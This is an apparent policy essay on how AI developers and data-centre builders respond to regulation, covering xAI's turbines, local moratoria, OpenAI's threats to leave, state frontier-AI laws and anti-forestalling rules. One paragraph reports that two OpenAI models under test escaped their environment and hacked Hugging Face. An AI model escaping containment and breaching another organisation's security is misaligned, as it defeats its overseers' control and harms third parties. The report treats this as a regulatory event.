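| Memphis, August 2024 | 16 | 105 MW | No |
| Memphis, March 2025 | 35 | 421 MW | No |
| Memphis, approved July 2025 | 15 | 247 MW | Yes |
| Southaven, December 2025 | 27 | 495 MW | No |
| Southaven, approved March 2026 | 41 | 1,200 MW | Yes |

### Across the state line in Southaven

xAI's second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, gets power from Mississippi. In July 2025, an xAI subsidiary bought land in Southaven, about a mile from the data centre. On July 25, an xAI vice president, Brent Mayo, told Mississippi's environmental regulator that the company could run turbines there without permits. The regulator agreed four days later, provided that each turbine stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. The first three arrived on August 1.

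The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines on the site by December could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold for a major source. The permanent plant that Mississippi approved in March 2026 uses different turbines and is limited to 423 tons. Per megawatt, the unpermitted turbines could emit almost ten times as much as the permitted ones. Part of that gap may come from comparing an opponent's estimate with a legal limit, but the gap is too large for that to be the only cause.

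xAI kept adding turbines. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* reports an allegation of six more by mid-April. The environmental law group Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, later counted 59 without permits in Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*.

The company argues that the turbines are temporary and mobile. Green Building Law Update's *Why xAI Is Likely to Prevail in NAACP Data Center Lawsuit* (2026) describes them as interim power until the data centre can connect to the grid. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, supported the company in a letter quoted in *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*, explaining that the state had classed the turbines as "mobile sources".

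The NAACP replies that putting a power plant on trailers does not make it mobile. Under federal standards, a turbine is stationary if it stays in place while operating, even if it is mounted on a vehicle. Mississippi's rules exempt 15 kinds of equipment from permits, and the NAACP points out that temporary equipment is not among them. It also notes that xAI laid concrete pads under the turbines, which would be expensive for temporary use.

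### Hurrying to build and avoiding a permit

xAI was not trying to beat a new rule, so this was not a pre-emptive launch. The permit requirement was decades old, and xAI relied on a classification that would put its turbines outside it. Uber had done much the same in San Francisco when it argued that its self-driving cars were not legally autonomous. If the turbines were really stationary, the trailers were an attempt at regulatory arbitrage through legal form.

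xAI was competing with other frontier developers and would have built quickly even if there had been no air rules, so the speed of construction is not evidence of avoidance. The exemption let it start the turbines earlier and freed it from the permit's pollution controls. Some of the Southaven turbines were running by October 2025, at least five months before the state approved the permanent plant. The NAACP acknowledges that xAI nonetheless chose to install catalytic pollution controls on 14 of the 27 turbines.

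Suppose a data centre contains $10 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over five years. If the chips have no source of power besides the turbines, each idle month costs about $167 million, and a five-month delay costs more than $800 million. The maximum penalty under the Clean Air Act is $124,426 a day for each violation, which over five months comes to about $19 million for one violation and $56 million for three. An order to switch the turbines off would therefore worry a developer much more than a fine.

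It is less clear whether xAI crossed the state line to find a more lenient regulator. It bought the Southaven site the same month Memphis granted its permit, after a long public fight. But the same federal law applies in both states, and officials in Memphis had accepted a nearly identical exemption. The Southaven site had also been a power plant, which made it a convenient place for turbines. Mayo had told a public meeting that xAI would be "copying and pasting" what it did at the first data centre. The NAACP interprets this as a plan to use unpermitted turbines again, though Mayo may have meant the construction as a whole.

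### A lawsuit the government tried to stop

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised new standards for gas turbines in January 2026. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, the agency ruled that turbines like xAI's need permits before they run. The new standards still set weaker emission limits for temporary turbines, defined as those that stay in one place for no more than two years.

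The EPA did not enforce this ruling against xAI. The NAACP sued in April under a clause that lets private citizens enforce the Clean Air Act. In June, government lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (Department of Justice, 2026) that the suit threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations, and that citizens cannot enforce the law when the government chooses not to. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin joined the request in July, according to *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026).

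Judge Debra Brown denied the government's request on October 20 and xAI's motion to dismiss ten days later. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan for meeting federal air standards. That removes xAI's main defence, but she has not yet decided whether the company broke the law. Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) reports that the government has meanwhile filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit.

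A regulator's promise not to enforce a law protects a company less when private citizens can enforce it. xAI had Mississippi's approval and the federal government's support, but it still faces an order to shut down its turbines because Congress gave neighbours the right to sue.

The EPA has since been making it easier to power data centres. In July, it announced that its Acid Rain Program does not cover power plants with no connection to the public grid (EPA, 2026). A developer can now avoid that programme by keeping its plant off the grid, even if the plant burns the same fuel as a connected one. *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* (Jones, 2026) describes further proposals on permits, some of which could affect when construction may begin. Most of the proposals were not yet binding in mid-October.

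### Local pauses and bans

Towns and counties, by contrast, have been restricting data centres. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) counts both temporary moratoria and outright bans. Cornfield's *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than any other US county, paused approvals of data centres and substations for 12 months.

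Many of these limits are temporary. Nashville's year-long pause ended on December 1, and developers can now apply under stricter zoning rules the city passed in July, according to Focal News' *Nashville's Data Center Moratorium Ends Dec. 1, Opening Door to New Projects* (2026). Memphis chose a short pause instead of a one-year moratorium.

Local limits had stopped very little construction when Tom's Hardware published *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The three delayed projects would use 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts the industry expected to bring online in 2027. Many of the bans probably cover places where nobody had proposed a data centre, and others exempt projects already under way. The count also leaves out developers who expected a ban and chose another county.

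### Microsoft's application in Aurora

If developers race to beat these limits, applications should cluster just before the votes. The clearest reported case is in Aurora, Colorado, where Microsoft wants to build a 385,000-square-foot data centre. The city began reviewing its application hours before the council voted to pause new data centres, according to Focal News' *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026).

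The timing looks suspicious but does not establish a motive. Plans for a building of that size take months to prepare, so Microsoft must have started well before the vote. It may have hurried the last step, or the city may simply have reached the application that day. Microsoft's internal schedule could settle this, as could drafts showing that it filed before its plans were ready.

One application cannot show how common the practice is. There appears to be no national count of applications filed before and after moratoria. Local governments record the date of every filing, so a count would be fairly easy to make, and it would be more informative than a list of suspicious cases. It would have to allow for cases where a burst of applications prompted the moratorium vote.

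### When a project is safe from a new rule

Whether Microsoft gained anything by filing in time depends on vested rights, the doctrine that determines when a developer may finish a project under the old rules. In most US states, the developer must have a valid permit and have spent substantial money relying on it. California's Supreme Court applied this strictly in 1976, ruling against Avco, a developer that had spent about $2 million preparing its land but had no building permit.

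Other states protect developers earlier. In Washington, a complete application for a building permit locks in the rules the city must apply. North Carolina law exempts projects with building permits, and some with complete applications, from most moratoria. Charlotte's 150-day pause in June 2026 followed this pattern, according to The Real Deal's *Charlotte giving red light to data center projects for 150 days* (2026).

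Colorado law also favours developers. A city must generally judge an application for a specific site under the rules in force when the developer submitted it, unless the city immediately needs a new rule to protect public health or safety. Microsoft would therefore have a good argument for review under Aurora's old rules if its application was complete enough to count as submitted. Aurora could still reject the project under those rules. In California, Microsoft would have no vested right, because it has no permit and has built nothing.

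Because of these differences, a rush should appear in Colorado as extra applications, some of which never lead to a building, and in California as early construction. A developer in Colorado only has to finish its paperwork before the vote, which costs little, and it can abandon the project later. A developer in California has to obtain a permit and start building, so it risks far more money.

### Strict data laws that attracted data centres

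A rule can also attract data centres. Many countries restrict the transfer of personal data abroad, and a company can comply by processing the data locally. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) covers 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. By 2024, 71 of them had restrictions at least as strict as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

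The study measures how much the number of data centres opened each year changed after a country adopted such a law, then subtracts the change over the same years in countries that had not adopted one. For example, if openings rise from three a year to five in a country with a new law, and from three to four elsewhere, the estimated effect is one extra data centre a year.

The average effect was 0.68 extra data centres a year, or 21%, but the standard error was 0.97, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about one fewer a year to two or three more. The result was clearer in countries whose industries sell mostly to final customers, and so probably handle more personal data, which gained about 1.3 a year, or 33%. Richer countries gained about one a year, though the evidence for that was weaker.

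Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested six subgroups, so one or two could have stood out by chance. After they corrected for this, neither result was statistically significant, but both were when they also limited the influence of extreme values. Two other checks support their explanation. Openings did not rise in the years before the laws, as they might have if the laws had followed a boom. Openings of cryptocurrency mining facilities, which do not handle personal data, did not change in response to the laws, so a general government push for data centres is a less likely cause.

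The economists also found no sign that the laws pushed data centres into neighbouring countries. They did not test for moves between continents, which they consider unlikely because users need servers nearby. That reason is weaker for AI training, which can happen far from users. Their data cover all kinds of data centres, so the study provides little evidence about where a company would train its next model.

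### Power, tax, land and chips

Power is probably more important than regulation in choosing a site. xAI brought in turbines because it could not wait for the grid. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found that strict data laws attracted more data centres where electricity was cheap, which suggests that even a rule requiring local processing works better where power is affordable.

Taxes can matter almost as much, because a data centre's equipment costs far more than its building. A state that exempts $10 billion of servers from a 6% sales tax saves the developer $600 million, and more each time the developer replaces them. A hundred acres of land at $1 million an acre would cost only $100 million. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it.

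Within the United States, chip supply mainly affects when a developer can open a data centre, because the developer can ship chips to any state. Abroad, American export controls can rule out a site. Once a developer has its chips, it loses money every month they sit idle, so it has a strong reason to prefer the site where it can get power and permits soonest.

A local moratorium is therefore most likely to move a project to a nearby county with similar power lines and the same state taxes. But a county that is more lenient when the developer chooses it may tighten its rules before construction starts. *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Prince William County, which borders Loudoun, moved to end developers' right to build data centres without a specific vote of approval.

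## AI companies' threats to leave, their lobbying and whether they could move

A developer cannot take a finished data centre with it, but it can threaten to move its headquarters or keep its products out of a market. Between 2023 and 2025, the possibility of leaving came up in three disputes involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT:

| Dispute | Warning | What OpenAI did | What became of the rule |
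|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, May 2023 | OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply | Stayed | Became law in 2024, with lighter duties for general-purpose models |
| California's SB 1047, August 2024 | Companies and engineers would leave the state | Stayed | The governor vetoed it |
| OpenAI's restructuring, September 2025 | Executives had reportedly discussed leaving California | Stayed, and promised to keep its headquarters there | The state allowed the restructuring, with conditions |

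OpenAI never left, but each time it warned that it might, the government softened the rule, dropped it or reached a deal, so its staying doesn't prove the warnings were bluffs.

### Altman's warning to the EU

On May 24, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that his company could "cease operating" in the EU. He was threatening to withdraw a product rather than move the company, which had its headquarters in San Francisco. The remark was more conditional than the headlines suggested. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Altman promised to try to comply first and called the law "not inherently flawed". He worried that the draft might class large models such as GPT-4 as high-risk.

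Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules were not negotiable. Two days after saying OpenAI might leave the EU, Altman tweeted that it had no plans to do so, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). In September 2023, the company announced its first EU office, in Dublin.

The draft did become lighter, but probably not because of the threat. OpenAI had been lobbying for almost a year by then. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) uses European Commission documents to trace what the company asked for. Three employees met officials in June 2022, and OpenAI sent a seven-page paper in September. In it, the company argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system and opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for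 human work.

The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out that amendment. It no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk, and it gave the most powerful models a shorter list of duties. Altman may have known this was coming, because on the day of his warning he told Reuters he had heard the draft would be "pulled back". It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's lobbying contributed, since Microsoft and Google had asked for much the same change.

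### The warnings over SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to test those models for catastrophic risks, be able to shut them down and hire an outside auditor every year.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener. The company predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, and quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state. OpenAI did not say it would do either. Its nonprofit parent was already incorporated in Delaware, and the company still operated in San Francisco.

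Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He called the prediction a "tired argument" that the technology industry had also made, wrongly, about California's data privacy law. SB 1047 was a market-access rule that would have covered any company doing business in California, so a company could not have escaped it just by moving its offices.

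Wiener added that the letter didn't criticise any provision of the bill. That was slightly unfair, because OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing rules about biological and nuclear risks, which it considered a federal responsibility. But the letter gave no estimate of what the bill would cost or how many companies would leave.

Other developers were less opposed. Anthropic had criticised an earlier version of the bill, but *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reports that the company thought the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed the harms.

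Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody found out whether companies would have left. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, explains that SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and that it protects whistleblowers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their headquarters in California after the law took effect in January 2026. This is only weak evidence of how they would have responded to SB 1047, because SB 53 doesn't require the shutdown capability or outside audit that SB 1047 would have.

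### OpenAI's promise to stay in California

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a business that the nonprofit controlled. In 2025 it wanted to restructure so that investors could hold ordinary shares, and $19 billion of funding depended on the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could try to block the restructuring, because they supervise charities and charitable assets.

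That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the plan. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) reports that the company also told the San Francisco Chronicle it had "no plans to leave". OpenAI never publicly threatened to leave, but its statements don't contradict the Journal, since executives can discuss a move without planning one.

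Leaving California probably would not have freed OpenAI from the state's charity law, which covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI did both, and Attorney General Rob Bonta could have gone to court over those assets even if the company's executives had been working in Texas.

The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed an agreement on October 27. The attorney general promised not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI promised to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new company in California. The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters, and he can hire experts to review the move at OpenAI's expense.

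OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California is subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance OpenAI's mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. If the directors concluded that the mission required a move, they could give notice and argue that the agreement allowed it. The agreement covers only the headquarters. OpenAI wrote that it would hire more people in California, but it set no minimum number and accepted no limit on where it trains its models.

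Bonta still presented the promise as a success, telling Fortune (2025) that his office had secured a commitment that OpenAI would "remain right here in California". Asianet Newsable cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had personally given Bonta this assurance about two weeks earlier, and that it helped win approval. If so, the talk of leaving may have allowed OpenAI to offer staying in exchange for approval.

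It is unclear whether that made Bonta more lenient. OpenAI had made its main concession, leaving the nonprofit in control, in May, four months before the report. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) shows that Delaware's attorney general did not object either, although OpenAI had no headquarters there to move. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) describes a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits that had asked the state to go much further and transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to an independent organisation. OpenAI's nonprofit instead received about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion.

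### The argument that rules help China

A company can also argue, without threatening to leave, that rules will drive AI development abroad. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, reports that OpenAI cited competition from China in arguing against state AI bills as well as copyright restrictions. On this view, American developers would stay but fall behind.

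California can apply its rules to a company in Texas that sells to Californians, but not to a Chinese developer that has no business in the state, so Wiener's answer to the relocation warning does not work for such a developer.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes three assumptions behind the argument that a country should avoid regulating AI to stay ahead of its rivals: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows development a lot, and that a faster country is a safer one. It notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. It reports that some companies find well-designed rules make development smoother, and cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. It also argues that removing safeguards would make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier for everyone, including a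 country's adversaries.

The shrinking gap does not settle the matter, because a delay uses up a larger share of a short lead. If American developers are six months ahead, a rule that delays each release by three months halves their lead, while a two-day delay hardly affects it. So the dispute depends mostly on how long a particular rule delays releases. Publishing a safety protocol and reporting incidents probably takes staff time without holding up training, whereas a licence required before each release could delay that release for months. The environmental evidence is also indirect, since a factory owner rarely has to worry that a competitor will gain a lasting military advantage.

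### Federal law in place of state law

For a company that dislikes a state law, a federal law that overrides it is better than moving, because the company escapes the rule and keeps its offices, staff and customers. Suppose a state law costs a developer $30 million a year, and a $20 million lobbying campaign has a 10% chance of overriding it for ten years. The expected saving is $30 million, which is more than the campaign costs. Several developers could also share that cost.

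In its 2024 letter, OpenAI gave a less selfish reason, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that federal agencies know more about weapons and national security. Both points are reasonable if Congress passes a safety law, but if it overrides state laws without replacing them, developers will have fewer rules to follow.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list laws it considered a problem. He also threatened to withhold some federal grants from states with AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the government would have to persuade a court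 or Congress to override one.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found no indication by mid-June that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and Republicans sponsored some of them.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident, although California's SB 53 did not require it to. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed, by covering models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under its proposal, developers would have to watch for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as conduct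 that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

Newsom set up a working group in September to suggest improvements to the state's AI safety laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, describes the letter Anthropic sent Newsom on October 15. Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators report risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if he saw a near-term risk of catastrophe. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Outside auditors would work inside the leading developers, which would pay for them through a state-run fund. OpenAI sent its own recommendations five days later, supporting auditors and shutdown controls but not court orders to block models.

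Anthropic had also been circulating a draft federal bill, which Politico published on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

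Newsom's own proposal of November 18 went further than either company's. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that it would set minimum safety standards, require outside oversight, limit recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), and let the state shut down AI systems in an emergency. The legislature would have to pass most of this, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

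Two days before the announcement, Bonta had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so the company's promise to stay in California had evidently not made him much more lenient. He alleged that OpenAI had tested a dangerous product without proper safeguards and misled the public. OpenAI objected that he had singled it out for a problem that every major developer had identified.

### Sincere and self-interested readings

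If these requests are sincere, the explanation is that events changed the companies' minds. OpenAI asked for a duty that would have applied to its own accident. Anthropic proposed that a court be able to stop Anthropic's research, and its position is broadly consistent with its qualified support for SB 1047 two years earlier.

Self-interest is another possible explanation. A company that expects stricter rules can gain by proposing milder ones first. Large developers can afford auditors more easily than small competitors can, and a federal law that overrides state laws could protect them from measures like Newsom's plan. OpenAI gave reason for suspicion when it lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for regulation. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that the company boasted of its safety measures but resisted making them a legal minimum.

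Some executives may simply want predictable rules. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that executives at frontier developers found the Trump administration's improvised controls more damaging than anything President Biden had proposed. Biogen had a similar reason for choosing Cambridge, where it knew what the city would require.

The requests fit more than one of these motives, so it is more useful to look at what each company accepts when a rule would hurt it. OpenAI accepted duties during training but not court orders that could stop a release. Anthropic accepted court orders, although its federal draft made them hard to obtain and would have weakened some states' powers. Both companies were willing to accept more regulation than SB 53 imposes but opposed or left out measures that Newsom later proposed.

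### Whom the state laws cover

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

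California's definition depends on the models a developer has trained and its revenue, wherever it has its headquarters. A company that moved from San Francisco to Austin would therefore still meet it. California would need some connection to the company to enforce the law, but selling to Californians would probably be enough. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the farms were in other states.

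Leaving California might help a developer avoid the state's rules on models it uses only internally. SB 53 requires large developers to consider the risks of such models. A developer with no staff, servers or customers in the state could argue that California has no authority over them. A developer that still had customers there could make the same argument about its internal models, but it would have to follow the rest of the law.

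Releasing a model early would achieve even less. New York's main duties, like California's, apply to a developer however old its models are, so launching in December 2026 would not avoid them. California also requires a developer to publish a report with each new or substantially changed model. Launching a model before SB 53 took effect avoided the report for that model only, and only until the developer substantially changed it.

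Staying below the revenue threshold is an easier way to avoid most of the duties. Splitting a company in two would not work, because California adds affiliates' revenue together. But a new laboratory with billions of dollars in investment and no product to sell could train a very powerful model and remain exempt from the rules for large developers.

The legislators behind the three laws have also asked the companies to do more than the laws require. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, proposes an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up. A company that signed would still be bound if it moved, but a competitor could refuse to sign.

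### Whether a developer could leave the United States

Unlike leaving California, leaving the United States could free an AI developer from American law, at least if the developer also gave up its American customers. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop such a move and probably would. To become independent of the US government, a company would have to move its chips, money, staff and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which let anyone who has them run the model.

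Chips are the hardest to move. A frontier developer would need to take millions of them, whereas smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. Taking controlled chips abroad counts as an export even if nobody sells them, and the president can tighten export controls without asking Congress. Many of the chips belong to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which rent them to developers and have nearly all their AI data centres in the United States. If a developer left without its chips, the government could press manufacturers, which depend on American equipment and software, not to sell it new ones.

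Moving money would be nearly as difficult. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest, after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Any move would involve foreign interests, such as banks, landlords or governments. Most large foreign banks would also refuse to help, because they need access to the American financial system.

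The Supreme Court has ruled that this act does not authorise tariffs. Redwood Research considers the ruling irrelevant because a freeze, unlike a tariff, is a restriction rather than a tax. That seems right, but the act's exemption for information and informational materials could matter. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, and a developer could argue that model weights are information too. The government would then probably turn to export-control law.

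A large model's weights are physically easy to move because they fit on a few hard drives. The essay treats taking them abroad as illegal and likely to be noticed, because a powerful model would appear somewhere without a long training run. It is less certain that the move would be illegal. The Biden administration wrote an export rule for the weights of advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. A developer that copied its weights abroad in June 2025 might not have broken any export rule, though the government could have introduced a new one quickly.

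Staff are the hardest for the government to keep in the country. It can arrest executives who break export law, but it cannot easily stop hundreds of engineers from taking jobs abroad. Within days of OpenAI's board dismissing Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. But Microsoft already had the chips and the rights to use OpenAI's technology. An employer in a country without either would get only what the engineers remembered, which, according to the essay, would be too little to keep up with competitors.

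### The export-control order against Anthropic

The government soon used some of these powers against a company that was not trying to leave. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although a June executive order had called the arrangement voluntary.

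This is better evidence of federal reach than the examples in the essay, which mostly concern chips, banks and foreign companies. The department used export law against finished models from an American developer, and the developer complied. If the department can make a company withdraw a model from the market, it can probably stop the company from sending that model to a new headquarters abroad. But the restriction lasted only 19 days, so it is weak evidence of how courts would treat a permanent one.

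The order also gave developers a new reason to leave. A company that thinks the government may withdraw its best product without warning has more to gain from moving to another country, even if that same government power makes the move harder.

### Objections to the Redwood analysis

One objection is that developers are already building data centres overseas, including in the Gulf states. A company could leave its existing chips where they are and put all its new ones abroad. If its computing power doubled every year, three-quarters would be abroad after two years. This gradual move is more realistic than a sudden departure, but the government would have two years to notice and could refuse export licences for the new chips. Data centres owned by American cloud companies would also remain under American influence abroad.

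Another objection is that the Trump administration has let companies sell advanced chips to China, which suggests it cares less about keeping AI at home than the essay assumes. Redwood Research replies that these sales earn money for American chipmakers, and that the government can stop them later, whereas it could not easily bring back a company that had left. For these reasons, a president might allow the sales and still block a departure. But the sales also show that commercial interests can outweigh security concerns, and a departing developer could offer to keep buying American chips and paying some American taxes.

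The president's legal powers are fairly clear, but whether he would use them is harder to predict. A later president might be on better terms with the country a developer wanted to join, or might care less about AI. The essay argues that both parties have treated AI as a matter of national security, so a change of government alone would probably not allow a developer to leave. A developer could perhaps leave gradually if the government tolerated it, but it could hardly leave quickly against the government's will and remain at the frontier.

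### Headquarters, training, staff and launches

Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, but it kept its Californian factory and opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and uses a very large data centre in Abilene, Texas. Each kind of move would affect different rules:

| What the developer moves | Rules it might escape | Rules that would still apply |
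|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, within the US | Some state taxes | State frontier laws and the EU AI Act, if it keeps its customers there |
| Training, within the US | Local limits on power and land | The same laws, plus federal export controls |
| Staff, within the US | The old state's employment law | The same laws |
| All of these, to another country | Much of US law, if it also gives up American customers | The EU AI Act, if it sells in Europe, and US controls on chips |
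| Product launches, by withholding them | The law of the market it gives up | The law where it is based |

Withholding a product is the easiest of these to do and to reverse, and several companies have done it in Europe, but it is expensive. California has about 12% of the US population, so a developer with $10 billion in annual American revenue, spread evenly, would lose about $1.2 billion a year by leaving that market. It would not leave to avoid SB 53 if the law cost it $20 million a year. It might have more reason to escape Newsom's proposed shutdown power, because losing a flagship model for two months could cost it over $1.6 billion nationwide. But to escape that power, it would have to give up both its customers and its headquarters in California, because keeping its offices in San Francisco would leave it within reach of the state's courts.

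## How to write rules that do not reward early launch or relocation

Whether a company gains by launching early or relocating depends largely on how legislators word the exemption for existing systems and the criteria for which companies the law covers. Tax, zoning and pollution law offer several tested ways to remove that gain. All of them have drawbacks, which often affect people who were not trying to avoid the law.

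### Setting the cut-off date at the announcement

If the cut-off date is the day the government announces the rule, nobody can qualify for the exemption by acting after the announcement. British tax law calls such clauses anti-forestalling rules. When the UK government decided to charge 20% value added tax on private school fees from 1 January 2025, parents could have avoided it by paying years of fees in advance. According to *VAT on private school fees*, from the British tax authority HMRC, the tax also applied to fees paid from 29 July 2024 for terms starting in January 2025 or later. Without that clause, a family paying three years of fees at £15,000 a year on 30 July would have saved £9,000.

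According to the accountants Armstrong Watson (2024), the government considered 29 July a fair date because it published the details and draft legislation that day. The draft also stopped schools from avoiding the tax through connected companies.

But the Labour Party had promised the tax before it won the election on 4 July, so parents could act before the announcement. ICAS's *VAT on private school fees*, from a professional body for accountants, quotes the government acknowledging reports that more parents were paying in advance. HMRC said it would challenge earlier payments if the school had not yet set the fees for those terms. Parents who had paid in June for terms whose fees were already set were therefore in a strong position. Nash had predicted this kind of rush to act before an announcement.

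A cut-off at announcement also works badly if the rule changes a lot afterwards. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than three years before it became law, and the proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models. An April 2021 cut-off would have denied an exemption to models released after that date, even though nobody had yet drafted the duties they would need exemption from. Legislators can reduce this problem by tying the cut-off to the publication of a nearly final text.

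### Pausing activity while officials write the rule

In the early 1980s, the agency that plans development around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, needed several years to write a new land-use plan. Runoff from roofs and roads was clouding the unusually clear lake, where pollutants stay for hundreds of years. Lazarus (2003), in *Celebrating Tahoe-Sierra*, explains that the agency feared its planning would set off a rush to build before the plan took effect. It therefore stopped nearly all building on the most sensitive land for 32 months.

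Landowners sued, arguing that the government had taken their property without paying for it. They relied on a 1992 case in which the US Supreme Court required compensation for a regulation that removed all economically beneficial use of land. In 2002 the Court ruled against them by six votes to three in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that courts must consider the property as a whole, including its future use. The Court reasoned that a temporary ban does not make land worthless, because the land recovers its value when the ban ends (Dumas, 2003).

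Stevens also considered what would happen if governments had to pay for every moratorium. Officials might hurry their plans or stop using moratoria, and landowners would then have "incentives to develop their property quickly" before a plan was ready. The Supreme Court thus accepted preventing a race to build as a good reason for a moratorium, though nobody had measured how many Tahoe owners would have rushed.

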